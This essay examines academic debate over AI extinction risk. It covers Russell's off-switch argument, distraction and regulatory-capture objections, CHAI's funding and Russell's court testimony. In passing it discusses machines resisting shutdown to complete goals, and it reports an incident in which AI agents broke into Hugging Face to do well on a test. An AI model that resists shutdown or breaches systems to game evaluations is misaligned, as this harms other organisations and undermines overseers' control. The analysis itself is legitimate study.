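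Russell's coffee-fetching machine would avoid being switched off just to finish its task, without fear or any wish to live. Yann LeCun has argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in, but this machine would not need one to protect itself. It would not need to be sentient either, so Ng's remark that researchers were not on the path to sentience also misses the argument.

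Russell's reply refutes Searle's claim that we are safe because computers have no motives. Even if Searle is right that computers don't really think, a computer with no inner life could still do everything Russell fears.

But a more modest version of Searle's objection still holds. If we know what a person wants, we can predict what she will do in new situations, because she will still want it. If a machine only behaves as though it had a goal, it may stop doing so in a new situation, and we can't assume that it will pursue the goal by every available means. Russell's argument applies most clearly to a machine that explicitly searches for the plan with the highest score. Language models are not built that way, so researchers have to test them to find out how consistently they pursue goals.

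The Hugging Face incident is one such piece of evidence. The models found an unauthorised way to do well on a test and breached another company's defences to use it. This is closer to what Russell's theory predicts than to a system whose goals break down outside its training. One episode in a hacking test is much weaker evidence of whether they would resist being switched off. The incident doesn't affect Searle's philosophical argument, because he never denied that a computer could behave exactly as if it had a motive.

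## Faculty who say the warnings divert attention or serve companies

A professor can object to the effects of extinction warnings whether or not the danger is real. Some Stanford faculty think the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Andrew Ng has also accused large companies of spreading fear to get rules that would hold back their competitors.

### Manning and Li

In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, Christopher Manning complained that the "obsession" with superintelligent AI led people to spend their energy on abstract future problems instead of the problems of 2023. He was answering a question about Elon Musk's view that AI was the greatest existential threat to humanity, in an interview with Folia, the University of Amsterdam's news site (van den Beukel, *Honorary doctor Chris Manning*, 2023). Manning saw no reason why AI would take over the planet,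 but he was not sceptical about the technology in general, since he expected computers to understand language fully one day.

In a 2025 talk on the safety of language models, Manning apparently said his field hardly discussed the risk that should worry it most. Cheap AI could raise the return on capital, concentrate wealth and put people out of work, which could lead to populist uprisings and violence. He did not expect a "singularity" this decade or next, and thought it might never happen. Since he also predicts large-scale harm, he seems to object less to thinking about the future than to the particular future Russell describes.

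Fei-Fei Li, long a co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is more accommodating. When the host of the radio programme Science Friday asked whether she rejected the idea that AI posed an existential threat, she asked to be "more nuanced". She said that as a scholar she respected the discussion, and that Stanford colleagues studied everything from the Roman Empire to bacteria. But she considered disinformation, changes to jobs, bias and invasions of privacy more urgent. Her comparison gives the subject legitimacy as scholarship, but not the urgency that would justify emergency laws.

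Li has also called these social harms potentially "catastrophic", according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*. Headlines could make her sound more dismissive than she was. Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse* reports that she found the widespread "doom and gloom" overblown, a milder claim than its title.

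On 4 October 2023 Li appeared in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had become known in 2012 for their results on ImageNet, the image database her team built. Radical Ventures, the investment firm that organised the event, said the two had never shared a stage before. University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands to talk about responsible AI* reports that Li agreed the risks were serious and wanted investment in public institutions to help guide the technology. She described her attitude as "a sense of urgency of responsibility". She also said she had grown "personally anxious" about AI around 2018, well before ChatGPT, as CP24 (2023) reported.

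Li mostly argues that some dangers are more urgent than others, which is a weaker claim than Manning's. She could be right that disinformation is more urgent even if nobody who works on extinction risk would otherwise have worked on disinformation.

Her priorities have changed little since. In an interview that Huxiu published as *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she worried about deepfakes and about teachers the technology was leaving behind. But she also told Bloomberg TV in 2026 that the industry had not convincingly explained AI's benefits and that growing American scepticism was a risk for the whole world, according to Inc. Russia. She has a stake in how the public sees AI, since the chip company AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy her company, World Labs, for about $8.2 billion.

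HAI has no common position. James Landay, one of its founders, is on the early list of signatories to the pause letter, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson signed the CAIS statement. Outside the two faculties, several researchers objected that the pause letter gave speculative risks priority over harms the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, describes these objections, and Hanna and Bender made a similar case in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*.

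### The distraction argument

Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Warnings of extinction attract attention, money and legislators' time.
2. Without the warnings, much of this would have gone to present harms.
3. Present harms deserve it more.
4. So the warnings move resources to a less deserving problem.

The warnings helped to bring about FLI's grants and Russell's centre at Berkeley. Critics who say the warnings divert resources need evidence that those resources would otherwise have gone to work on bias, fraud or privacy.

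The philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues looked for such evidence in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, which organised the pause letter, so the group is not neutral. They considered four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for that future. They asked whether each was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would reduce efforts on present harms. They concluded that the distraction claims were "largely unsupported".

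The best evidence from those who deny that the warnings divert attention is what governments did while extinction was in the news. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. This refutes the claim that politicians would attend only to extinction, but nobody knows what they would have done without the warnings. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so efforts to address present harms can also lose political support for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

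Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit is a better example for the critics because it emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and his colleagues reply that climate summits likewise concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss or air pollution. That may justify the choice, but a summit lasts only a couple of days, so time spent on one subject leaves less for others.

The evidence on public attention is more reassuring. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe did not make readers care less about immediate harms, and Google searches related to AI ethics have held steady or grown. The search figures are weak evidence, though, because ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI. Interest in ethics might have grown faster without competition from warnings about catastrophe.

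The effect on funding is harder to judge because the two sides can read the same figures differently. Suppose foundations spend $10 million a year on AI's harms, all of it on present ones. Warnings of extinction then attract a new donor, and spending rises to $20 million, with $8 million going to preventing extinction. Present harms now receive $12 million, $2 million more than before, but their share has fallen from 100% to 60%. A critic may see the smaller share as diversion, while a defender points to the larger total. To settle the matter, they would need to know what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. Open Philanthropy's staff chose AI risk largely because the stakes seemed so large, so I doubt most of their money would have gone to algorithmic bias.

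Some resources are fixed, at least in the short run. A doctoral student writes one thesis, and a department with one vacancy hires one professor. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives researchers' limited resources as a reason to address urgent harms first. Swoboda and his colleagues also concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data can reduce present harms, but on some accounts of existential risk it would not help prevent a loss of control. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible about university departments, where Li and Manning have spent their careers, than about public opinion.

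Whether present harms deserve resources more than a possible AI catastrophe does depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Bristow and colleagues regard that likelihood as one of the root disagreements, since critics tend to think the chance of uncontrollable AI is negligible for the foreseeable future. They also find a difference in values. Critics give more weight to people who are already disadvantaged, while those worried about extinction want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations.

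Whether the warnings are a distraction depends on how likely extinction is, so critics who make this objection have to judge whether the warnings are true, which they had hoped to avoid. Money spent on preventing extinction is mostly wasted if the chance of it is practically zero. But if the chance is 5% or 10%, the median answers in AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys, someone could as easily call work on biased hiring software the distraction.

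The usual reply is that people can address both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan argued in TIME that doomsday risks were no reason to stop talking about present harms. According to Bristow and colleagues, the two camps support many of the same policies and share a concern about competitive pressure and companies' limited accountability. Some measures would also help with both kinds of harm. For example, an outside auditor could check a model for bias against job applicants and for the ability to break into computers. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks lawmakers must choose, but a department with one vacancy still has to decide which kind of harm its new hire will study.

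### Ng's charge against large companies

In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. "So they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction," he said, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He thought this fear could lead governments to require licences for AI, which "would crush innovation", though he favoured "thoughtful regulation". Business Insider noted that Ng had taught Sam Altman, whose company was an obvious target of the remark.

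Ng's argument also has three premises:

1. Some large AI companies warn that AI could cause human extinction.
2. Licensing would burden their smaller and open-source rivals more than it burdened them.
3. They give the warnings in order to get licensing or similar rules.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the CAIS statement that May, so the companies' leaders were certainly giving such warnings.

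Licensing would also plausibly favour large companies. A $2 million licence would cost a company that earns $10 billion a year 0.02% of its revenue, but would cost a start-up that earns $4 million half its revenue. Open-source developers face a further problem because they cannot recall or supervise copies of a model after releasing it. Percy Liang and others at Stanford and elsewhere argued in *Science* in 2024, without accusing anyone of bad faith, that some proposed rules could burden open developers disproportionately. But governments can exempt small developers. When Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, he proposed licences only for systems above a certain level of capability.

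Ng's claim about motives needs the most evidence, and the record is mixed. Altman's request for licences fits the claim. But in 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. A company trying to frighten legislators into strict rules would more likely have supported the bill. Perhaps OpenAI only wanted rules that suited it.

Companies can also have commercial reasons to play down extinction risk. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, wanted attention on current problems while his company was giving away open models. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, told reporters that protecting data and reducing misinformation mattered more than doomsday scenarios. If we discount executives' warnings because of their interests, we should discount their reassurances too.

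Swoboda and his colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives typically minimised the risks of their products. They also think it would be risky for a company to frighten the public on purpose, because it might get more regulation than it wanted. The comparison with tobacco isn't very close, because a cigarette company that admits its product kills people gives customers a reason to stop buying it, while an AI company that calls its future systems dangerously powerful is also telling investors that they will be powerful. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, combines suspicion of the companies' motives with the distraction argument, complaining that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption makes people ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

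In a September 2026 interview with NDTV, Russell responded to the claim that financial interest motivates the warnings. He said that Altman had warned about extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and so had no financial incentive. He added that Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control, "certainly didn't have any stock in tech companies".

Turing is a better example than Altman, whose early warnings came less than a year before he acquired a financial interest by co-founding OpenAI in December 2015. Russell slightly overstated the case when he added that there were no technology companies in 1951, since the company Ferranti delivered a computer to Turing's university that February. But nobody was selling AI then, so the fear cannot have started as a marketing strategy. Russell's own 2003 warning about extinction would also have been a good example.

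But Russell was mainly answering people who think the companies want to raise their share prices, whereas Ng accused the companies of seeking rules that would hold back competitors. Showing that the warnings are old does not answer Ng's accusation, because an executive can sincerely believe a warning for years and then find it useful against a rival.

Ng's charge fits executives much better than professors. Russell has no market for a licensing system to protect, and licensing could make research harder for university laboratories that rely on open models. He told NDTV that companies should have to meet "non-negotiable preconditions" before releasing a system, as aircraft and medicine manufacturers do. Those conditions would probably be hardest for the companies with the most powerful systems to meet. Professors can have other interests, such as grants and company posts, but having those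 does not make them the monopolists Ng described.

Sincere professors may still help companies get the rules they want. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance behind laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers profited because the legal shops were closed, while Baptists sincerely supported the laws on moral grounds and gave them a respectability that bootleggers could not. Professors could likewise make AI regulation respectable while company lobbyists wrote the details, so anyone worried about this has reason to check the details of a proposed rule, including its exemptions.

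Even if Ng were right about the companies' motives, the danger could still be real. Readers would need evidence other than the companies' warnings to judge it.

### Joint work on evidence

Some faculty who disagree about extinction have agreed on how governments should learn more about AI's risks. In September 2024 Li, Liang, Dawn Song and others published a proposal called "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy". Song had signed the CAIS statement, but Li and Liang had not. Another author, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, had co-written one of the essays against the statement.

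They proposed more research on AI's risks, more openness from developers, better monitoring of harm after a system's release, and better defences. They also wanted to reduce the divisions among AI researchers. One of their main ideas was to measure "marginal risk", the danger a system adds beyond existing tools. For example, an examiner would ask how much more a chatbot helps someone make a weapon than a search engine does. The answer can interest people whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 20%.

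In June 2025, Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment completed a report on advanced AI for California's governor. They advised policymakers to also consider harms nobody has seen yet, and observed that people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive. This goes beyond Li's earlier position in Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, whose headline quotes her as more concerned about risks that are "here and now".

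Critics of evidence-based policy worry that governments will wait too long to act. In 2025 Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (lead author on the off-switch paper) warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. They wanted governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document their systems and report risks. The 2024 proposal also called for more openness from developers, so the two groups agree on many of the first steps. They could still disagree about a danger that gives no clear evidence until it is too late to act, the kind Russell fears most.

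## Money, outside jobs and the independence of the endorsers

A professor's warning is better evidence if he gains nothing by giving it. If his income depended on people fearing AI, he might warn them whether or not the danger was real, which would move Goldman's likelihood ratio towards 1. The same applies to a professor who calls the danger remote while running a company that could suffer if people feared AI.

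The order of events supports Russell's independence. He raised the possibility of extinction in 2003 and began his public campaign in 2013, three years before the first large grant for his centre. He also had little reason to expect such a grant when he started, since even the Singularity Institute was raising less than $1 million a year in 2011.

So the money did not cause Russell's original concern, but it could have made it harder for him to change his mind later. It also helped him reach more people.

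### What Open Philanthropy paid for

When Open Philanthropy made the founding grant, Russell's other funding included his FLI award, about $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. The centre's later income came mostly from Open Philanthropy. The largest grant was a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates to January 2021. This is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the rate of the founding grant.

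Other grants went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that provides services to university research groups. For example, BERI hired machine learning engineers to work with CHAI after professors and students convinced the funder that the centre needed more engineering support.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | Founding CHAI | $5,555,550 | Open Philanthropy |
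| July 2017 | BERI | Work with CHAI | $403,890 | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2019 | BERI | Engineers for CHAI | $250,000 | Good Ventures |
| November 2019 | BERI | Researchers and other support for CHAI | $705,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2019 | Berkeley | Graduate students and postdocs | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| After November 2019 | Press Shop | Publicity for *Human Compatible* | $17,000 | Open Philanthropy |
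| January 2021 | Berkeley | Renewal for CHAI | $11,955,246 | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2022 | BERI | Computing cluster for CHAI | $1,126,160 | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2022 | BERI | Interns at CHAI | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| **Total** | | | **$20,712,846** | |

About $17.7 million of this went to the university and $3.0 million to BERI. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* gives a lower total, just over $17.1 million by June 2022. That figure seems to include only the grants to the university, and most of the remaining gap is probably because Open Philanthropy changed the renewal amount in April 2024.

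CHAI's other documented income is small by comparison. CHAI (2020) announced $799,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, and another $247,000 from the fund for BERI's work with the centre. Effective Altruism Funds had given over $120,000 by June 2022. On these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the documented money, or 86% if we include the three awards Russell already had in 2016.

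The true share is probably lower, because Open Philanthropy publishes each of its grants and many other donors do not. The sum also leaves out salaries the university pays and any government grants to CHAI's other professors. But Open Philanthropy supplied less than half only if CHAI received more than $19 million from sources missing from this list. Government money came late. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes an NSF-funded workshop in October 2022 as the centre's first with government funding.

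### A circle of endorsements

Karnofsky's staff cited Russell's opinion as a reason to take AI risk seriously, then recommended grants for his centre and for publicising his book.

Russell had formed his opinion before the funders paid him anything, so their original reasoning was not circular. It would become circular if they treated the book's success, or the views of researchers at the centre, as new evidence that they had been right.

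The publicity grant is the clearest example of a funder paying to spread an endorsement, though it was less than 0.1% of the total. Open Philanthropy says the grant came after its November 2019 support for CHAI. Russell's book had come out that October, so the grant is unlikely to have influenced what he wrote. But someone who heard about the book through this publicity, and then learned that a large foundation also took AI risk seriously, could easily have mistaken the two for independent sources.

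Giving What We Can's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* explains that the charity recommender used to recommend the centre because another evaluator, Founders Pledge, had judged it cost-effective. Giving What We Can also counted Open Philanthropy's funding as a sign of quality. A donor might therefore see three endorsements, from Russell, Open Philanthropy and Giving What We Can, although Open Philanthropy relied partly on Russell's endorsement and Giving What We Can relied partly on Open Philanthropy's. Founders Pledge's evaluation may have added new information. Open Philanthropy's praise of Russell on its grant page was less independent than it looked, because Berkeley staff had reviewed the page before publication.

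Two of Open Philanthropy's early technical advisers later took important posts in the field. Jacob Steinhardt became a Berkeley professor, and in March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,443,540 for a computing cluster that his laboratory would share with CHAI, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*. Dario Amodei became head of Anthropic, which sells AI systems and warns about their dangers. Neither man held these posts when he began advising Open Philanthropy, so there is no reason to think he gave his advice to get them. But the two men and the funder were connected closely enough that they should not count as three independent judges of the danger.

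### Selection or influence

The usual defence of such grants is that foundations fund people whose views they share, as a cancer charity funds people who think cancer research is worthwhile. CHAI is open about this, and Russell wrote in 2023 that its donors "share an interest in achieving its objective". On this account, the foundation chose people who were already worried and did not influence their beliefs.

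It is hard to tell from current funding whether a foundation chose professors who were already worried about AI or its grants influenced their views. Suppose 10 of a department's 40 professors are worried, and a foundation funds 8 of them. If nobody changes their mind, ten years later all 8 funded professors are worried, compared with 2 of the other 32. The grants seem to have had a large effect, but they changed no one's opinion. If 3 of the 8 would have lost interest without their grants, the money did have an effect, but an outsider would see the same numbers.

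A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed. In FLI's 2015 competition, about eight projects were funded only because Open Philanthropy added money. Those researchers and the applicants who narrowly missed should have been similar beforehand, so a large difference in what they later said and worked on would suggest that the grants had influenced them. No one seems to have published such a comparison, and with so few winners it could detect only a large effect.

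Statements that go against a funder's interests are also evidence of a professor's independence. Russell took military money from DARPA while campaigning against autonomous weapons, and he was still calling for a ban in *Nature* in 2023. In 2024, during the period covered by Open Philanthropy's renewal, he co-wrote the paper showing that a helpful machine may sometimes do best to avoid being switched off, a result that is awkward for his own proposal. Neither case proves that he is independent of the people who fund his work on extinction, but someone who simply said what his funders wanted would probably have avoided both.

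Money has a much clearer effect on how many people work on the problem. In the year to April 2023, CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers, and the centre added three postdocs and two graduate students. Russell gave talks or appeared in the media hundreds of times. Even if Open Philanthropy's funding never changed anyone's mind, it added people to one side of the argument and made that side easier to hear. A professor who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to start a centre to study it, so the number of worried researchers at Berkeley partly reflects what donors chose to fund.

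### Russell as a paid witness

In May 2026 Russell testified for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. Musk's lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour*, a less reliable source, reports that he was paid this rate for up to 40 hours of preparation and $1,500 an hour after that. It gives an expected total of $235,000, or 20% of his income for the year. The percentage may be wrong, because it implies an income of almost $1.2 million, which is high for a professor.

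OpenAI had tried to keep Russell out of court. Its lawyers wrote that he had "made a career giving public lectures warning that AI might kill off humanity", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a group critical of OpenAI, pointed out that Russell and Sam Altman had both signed a 2023 statement on extinction. Altman's signature is a good answer to the charge that the concern is absurd, but it does not show whether Russell benefits from repeating the concern.

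Stuart Russell does benefit from his warnings about AI, which account for much of his present fame. But he had already made his career with his research and textbook. His main professional honour of recent years, a 2022 award from the field's leading international conference, recognised research over an entire career.

The fee is a poor explanation of Russell's views, because they were public before Musk's lawyers hired him, but it gave him more reason to emphasise points that helped Musk. Even so, his testimony did not obviously help his client. He told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself threatening humanity, and Musk owned one of the companies in it. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) concluded that he had not answered the central legal question. The judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about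 AI's safety risks, and the jury rejected Musk's suit two weeks later (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### Company posts and holdings

Anca Dragan's job at Google DeepMind gives her an interest in the success of a company that builds advanced AI. The job can't explain her original concern, because she co-wrote the off-switch paper in 2016 and signed the CAIS statement as a Berkeley professor before she joined the company. A company would naturally choose someone like her to lead its safety work, so this again looks like selection. Her interests also conflict with one another. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a $775,000 gift to her Berkeley laboratory, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*.

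Pieter Abbeel co-founded Covariant, which made AI for warehouse robots. Amazon hired him and licensed the company's technology in August 2024, three months after he and his co-authors called for stricter oversight of the most advanced AI in the *Science* paper on extreme risks. That position would not obviously have helped his company or made him more attractive to Amazon, so his endorsement looks fairly independent. If he says little about the danger from now on, it will be harder to know whether he has changed his mind or is staying quiet because he works for Amazon.

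The record is less clear for Andrew Ng. When he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he was chief scientist at Baidu, which was spending heavily on AI. He had already co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses, and later founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to use AI, and AI Fund, which helps start AI companies. The licensing rules he opposes could hurt the companies he invests in, so he has a financial interest in opposing them. In April 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, which gave him a stake in a large company too.

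Ng may well have held the same opinion before he had any of these interests. He published no early statement comparable to Russell's 2003 textbook, and the AAAI panel on which he served did not report its members' individual views. But he gave reasons for his doubts, and people can assess those without knowing what he owns.

Fei-Fei Li had worked in the industry, for Google's cloud business in 2017 and 2018, before she said in 2023 that present harms were more urgent than extinction. She started World Labs the following year, so her stake in that company cannot explain her position. In June 2025, while running it, she helped write the California report advising policymakers to consider harms nobody had yet seen. An AI executive who was only protecting her investment would have had little reason to give regulators more dangers to consider.

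### What tenure protects

Tenure gives professors a good deal of freedom to say unpopular things about AI. Under the American Association of University Professors' 1940 statement on academic freedom, which most American universities broadly follow, a university may dismiss a tenured professor only for adequate cause or in extraordinary circumstances such as a financial emergency. Professors who speak as citizens should also be free from institutional censorship under the statement, but they should make clear that they are not speaking for the university. Russell's Berkeley title does not mean that the university shares his views.

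A tenured professor can therefore call AI an extinction risk, or call that idea nonsense, without losing their job. Steinhardt lacked this protection when he signed the CAIS statement as an assistant professor, as did the graduate students who signed the pause letter. Ng, an adjunct, also lacks it, though he hardly depends on Stanford for his income.

Tenure does not guarantee a professor grants, a computing cluster or consulting clients. This matters more in AI than in philosophy, because a philosopher can keep writing without a grant, while a machine learning researcher may be unable to run experiments. Open Philanthropy's two grants for computing clusters at Berkeley came to about $2.6 million, far more than a professor could pay out of a salary.

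Russell would still be a Berkeley professor if he announced that he had been wrong about the danger of AI. But his donors might stop supporting CHAI, and the students and postdocs they pay for would have to find other funding. A considerate supervisor could feel pressure not to change his position for their sake.

Dragan is on leave from Berkeley to work at Google, and her tenure does not prevent Google from dismissing her or restricting what she says about its unreleased systems. But as long as her leave lasts, she has a permanent post to return to, so she risks less by openly disagreeing with Google than colleagues who have only the company job.

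## From professors to laureates and company staff as the main voices after 2023

In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning in public that their work might lead to catastrophe. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks that now dominate AI. Deep learning researchers could hardly call them old-fashioned, as they could Russell.

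### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton announced in the New York Times on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering how his words affected the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly. People who give up a job to speak are usually sincere, although Hinton was 75 and had less to lose than a younger employee.

Hinton had changed his mind more about when advanced AI would arrive than about its dangers. In a 2015 conversation with Bostrom that Khatchadourian reported, he did not expect it before 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. By May 2023 he was predicting AI more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years, though "without much confidence".

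Hinton's new argument was that machines might have a better way of learning than people do. If a thousand copies of a neural network are each trained on different documents, they can pool the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what all of them have learned. People have to pass on knowledge by speaking and writing, which is far slower. Hinton also noticed that large language models had learned many more facts than any person, although they had about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

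That is a reason to expect very capable machines soon, but not to expect that people will lose control of them. Hinton's argument for loss of control was much the same as Omohundro's in 2008, that having more control helps with nearly any goal. Hinton didn't make the argument stronger by repeating it, but machine learning researchers were now hearing it from someone who understood their systems at least as well as they did.

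Bengio had known Russell's argument for years and had recommended *Human Compatible* on its cover in 2019. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, and that summer he wrote that he was 90% confident human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Before ChatGPT, he had thought it was at least decades away. Russell may have helped persuade him that the problem was real, but Bengio apparently needed to see better AI systems before he considered it urgent.

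Hinton and Bengio had worked together for decades and were reacting to the same products, so their changes of mind were not independent evidence. LeCun saw the same products and remained unconvinced. Hinton and Bengio also do not seem to have immediately changed the field's estimate of the risk, since the median chance of extinction in AI Impacts' surveys did not move between 2022 and autumn 2023. But nobody could plausibly claim any longer that only people outside deep learning were worried.

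In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks. "Nobel laureate" is an even easier label for journalists to use than "co-author of the standard textbook", but it is less relevant to whether AI is dangerous, because the Nobel committee was not judging his forecasts. Hinton was also an emeritus professor at Toronto, and Bengio was a professor in Montreal. Academics still gave many of the best-known warnings, but the most famous academic giving them was no longer someone at Berkeley.

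### Three witnesses at a Senate hearing

On 25 July 2023, Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified together before a US Senate subcommittee on technology and the law. All three wanted more oversight of AI, but the senators had different reasons to believe each of them.

| Witness | Main point | Reason to believe him | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, professor | The law should require a shutdown if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself | Decades of AI research and no AI company to protect | He had not built the newest models |
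| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | Human-level AI might be only years or a few decades away | He helped invent the methods and had changed his mind about them | Knowing how networks learn does not make someone a good forecaster |
| Dario Amodei, company head | In two to three years, AI might supply the missing steps for a biological attack | His staff had spent months testing models with biosecurity experts | His company could gain from rules that burden rivals |

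Amodei had information that the two academics lacked, because a company can test its models before anyone outside sees them. In February 2026, about two and a half years after the hearing, Anthropic warned that its latest models could knowingly give slight help with chemical weapons, according to Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026). That is much less help than Amodei had forecast, and with a different type of weapon, but it is a step in the direction he feared.

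The senators had more reason to be careful with Amodei's advice on policy. He asked for compulsory testing and auditing, which a rich company can afford more easily than a start-up can. Russell had nothing to sell, so his support for strict rules could reassure a senator who shared Ng's suspicion of the companies. His proposal to require the shutdown of any AI system that broke into other computers also turned out to be well chosen, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three years later.

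### Russell's evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

A federal court examined Russell's expertise more formally in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called him as their only expert witness on AI technology in the suit against OpenAI. At a hearing in March, OpenAI's lawyers accepted Russell's academic credentials but argued that his opinions were just personal views, Local News Matters reported.

Before a jury can hear an expert, an American judge has to decide whether he is qualified and whether his methods are reliable. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Russell's four opinions.

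| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Allowed |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks | Allowed |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Allowed |
| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

The judge found Russell qualified to discuss AI's power, risks and incentives, citing his Berkeley post and nearly fifty years of study. OpenAI complained that his opinion about incentives rested on his own word and an anonymous news article. The judge allowed it because of his experience in the field, including co-founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), and because he had cited evidence of massive private investment. This was fairly generous, since companies' incentives are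 at least as much a matter for economists as for computer scientists.

The judge excluded the opinion for which Russell is best known, on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. He had cited other people's estimates, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. The judge ruled that an expert cannot be a mere "conduit" for what other people have said outside court, and she thought unsupported probabilities were much more likely to prejudice the jury than to inform it.

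OpenAI's lawyer had described the numbers differently at the hearing, saying Russell had determined that the risk was 1% to 3% a year for ten years, or between 10% and 26% over the decade. If Russell had reached such an estimate by a method he could explain, the judge would have faced a harder decision. A witness who passes on an estimate without analysing it gives no further reason to believe it, however distinguished he is, just as the followers of Goldman's guru add no support by repeating the guru's views.

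The judge excluded testimony on AI extinction without ruling that catastrophe was unlikely. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told her the risks of extinction were real, she answered, "I believe you may believe that", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Molo replied that many experts agreed and called Russell the "foremost expert" in the world. She was not persuaded, but said a federal court might one day hold a trial on AI's dangers, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

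When Russell testified on 4 May, he therefore spoke mostly about other harms. ABC News lists discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis. OpenAI's lawyers objected that parts of this testimony were speculative and outside the scope of the case, according to the AI Law Wiki. Russell also described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", but he was not there to assess OpenAI's safety policies. eWeek judged that cross-examination had narrowed the relevance of his evidence.

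The jury found only that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission or whether Russell was right about AI.

### From vouching for outsiders to citing insiders

When Russell and Hawking recommended four small institutes to newspaper readers in 2014, the institutes needed Russell's reputation more than he needed theirs.

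An open letter from June 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", shows the relationship starting to change. In it, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to share it, and asked for protection for employees who raised concerns. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, evidently because they thought speaking openly was risky. Russell, Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter. The professors were still lending their names to lesser-known people, but these people had worked inside the companies.

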